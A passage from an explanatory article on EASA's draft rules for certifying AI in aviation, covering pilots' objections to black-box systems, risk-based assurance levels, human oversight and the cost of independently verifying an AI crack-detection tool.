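The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they turn inputs into decisions, and it wants AI to meet the same standards as other aircraft equipment.

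Applied literally, this would exclude many neural networks, however well they performed. According to mefby's summary of the 2026 draft, EASA says that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, so developers should define where it may operate and limit the remaining uncertainty. This seems more workable, since engineers can limit a network's authority from outside, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS. The association has a stronger case for demanding records that investigators can follow, because without them a failure could recur on another aircraft.

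EASA also proposes to match the amount of assurance work to the risk. Under the 2026 draft, a system that demonstrably makes the whole operation safer could qualify for assurance one level lower than its failures would normally require, unless a failure could be catastrophic. This could bring useful safety equipment into service sooner, but the estimated benefit may depend on how well operators catch the system's errors. If a developer assumes that pilots will catch 90% of them, but a realistic trial would show 60%, the developer is underestimating the remaining errors by a factor of four.

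Some developers are avoiding the harder levels for now. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in an EASA competition. It organises information and compares options, and its maker stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez advises training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 in the short term. He expects no approvals for Levels 2 and 3A before 2035, a timetable he attributes to EASA. Even when the pilot makes the decision, a Level 1 system's output still needs checking, because it can mislead the pilot by leaving out the best option.

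EASA suggests that a tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. Suppose a maintenance company uses AI to look for cracks in 200 X-ray images a day, and an inspector needs three minutes to read each one. Verifying every result takes ten hours, so the tool saves no inspection time. If the inspector reads only the 20 images the tool marks as doubtful, the work takes one hour, but nobody has checked the other 180. The company then needs evidence that the tool rarely misses a crack, and the inspector's signature can't replace that evidence.
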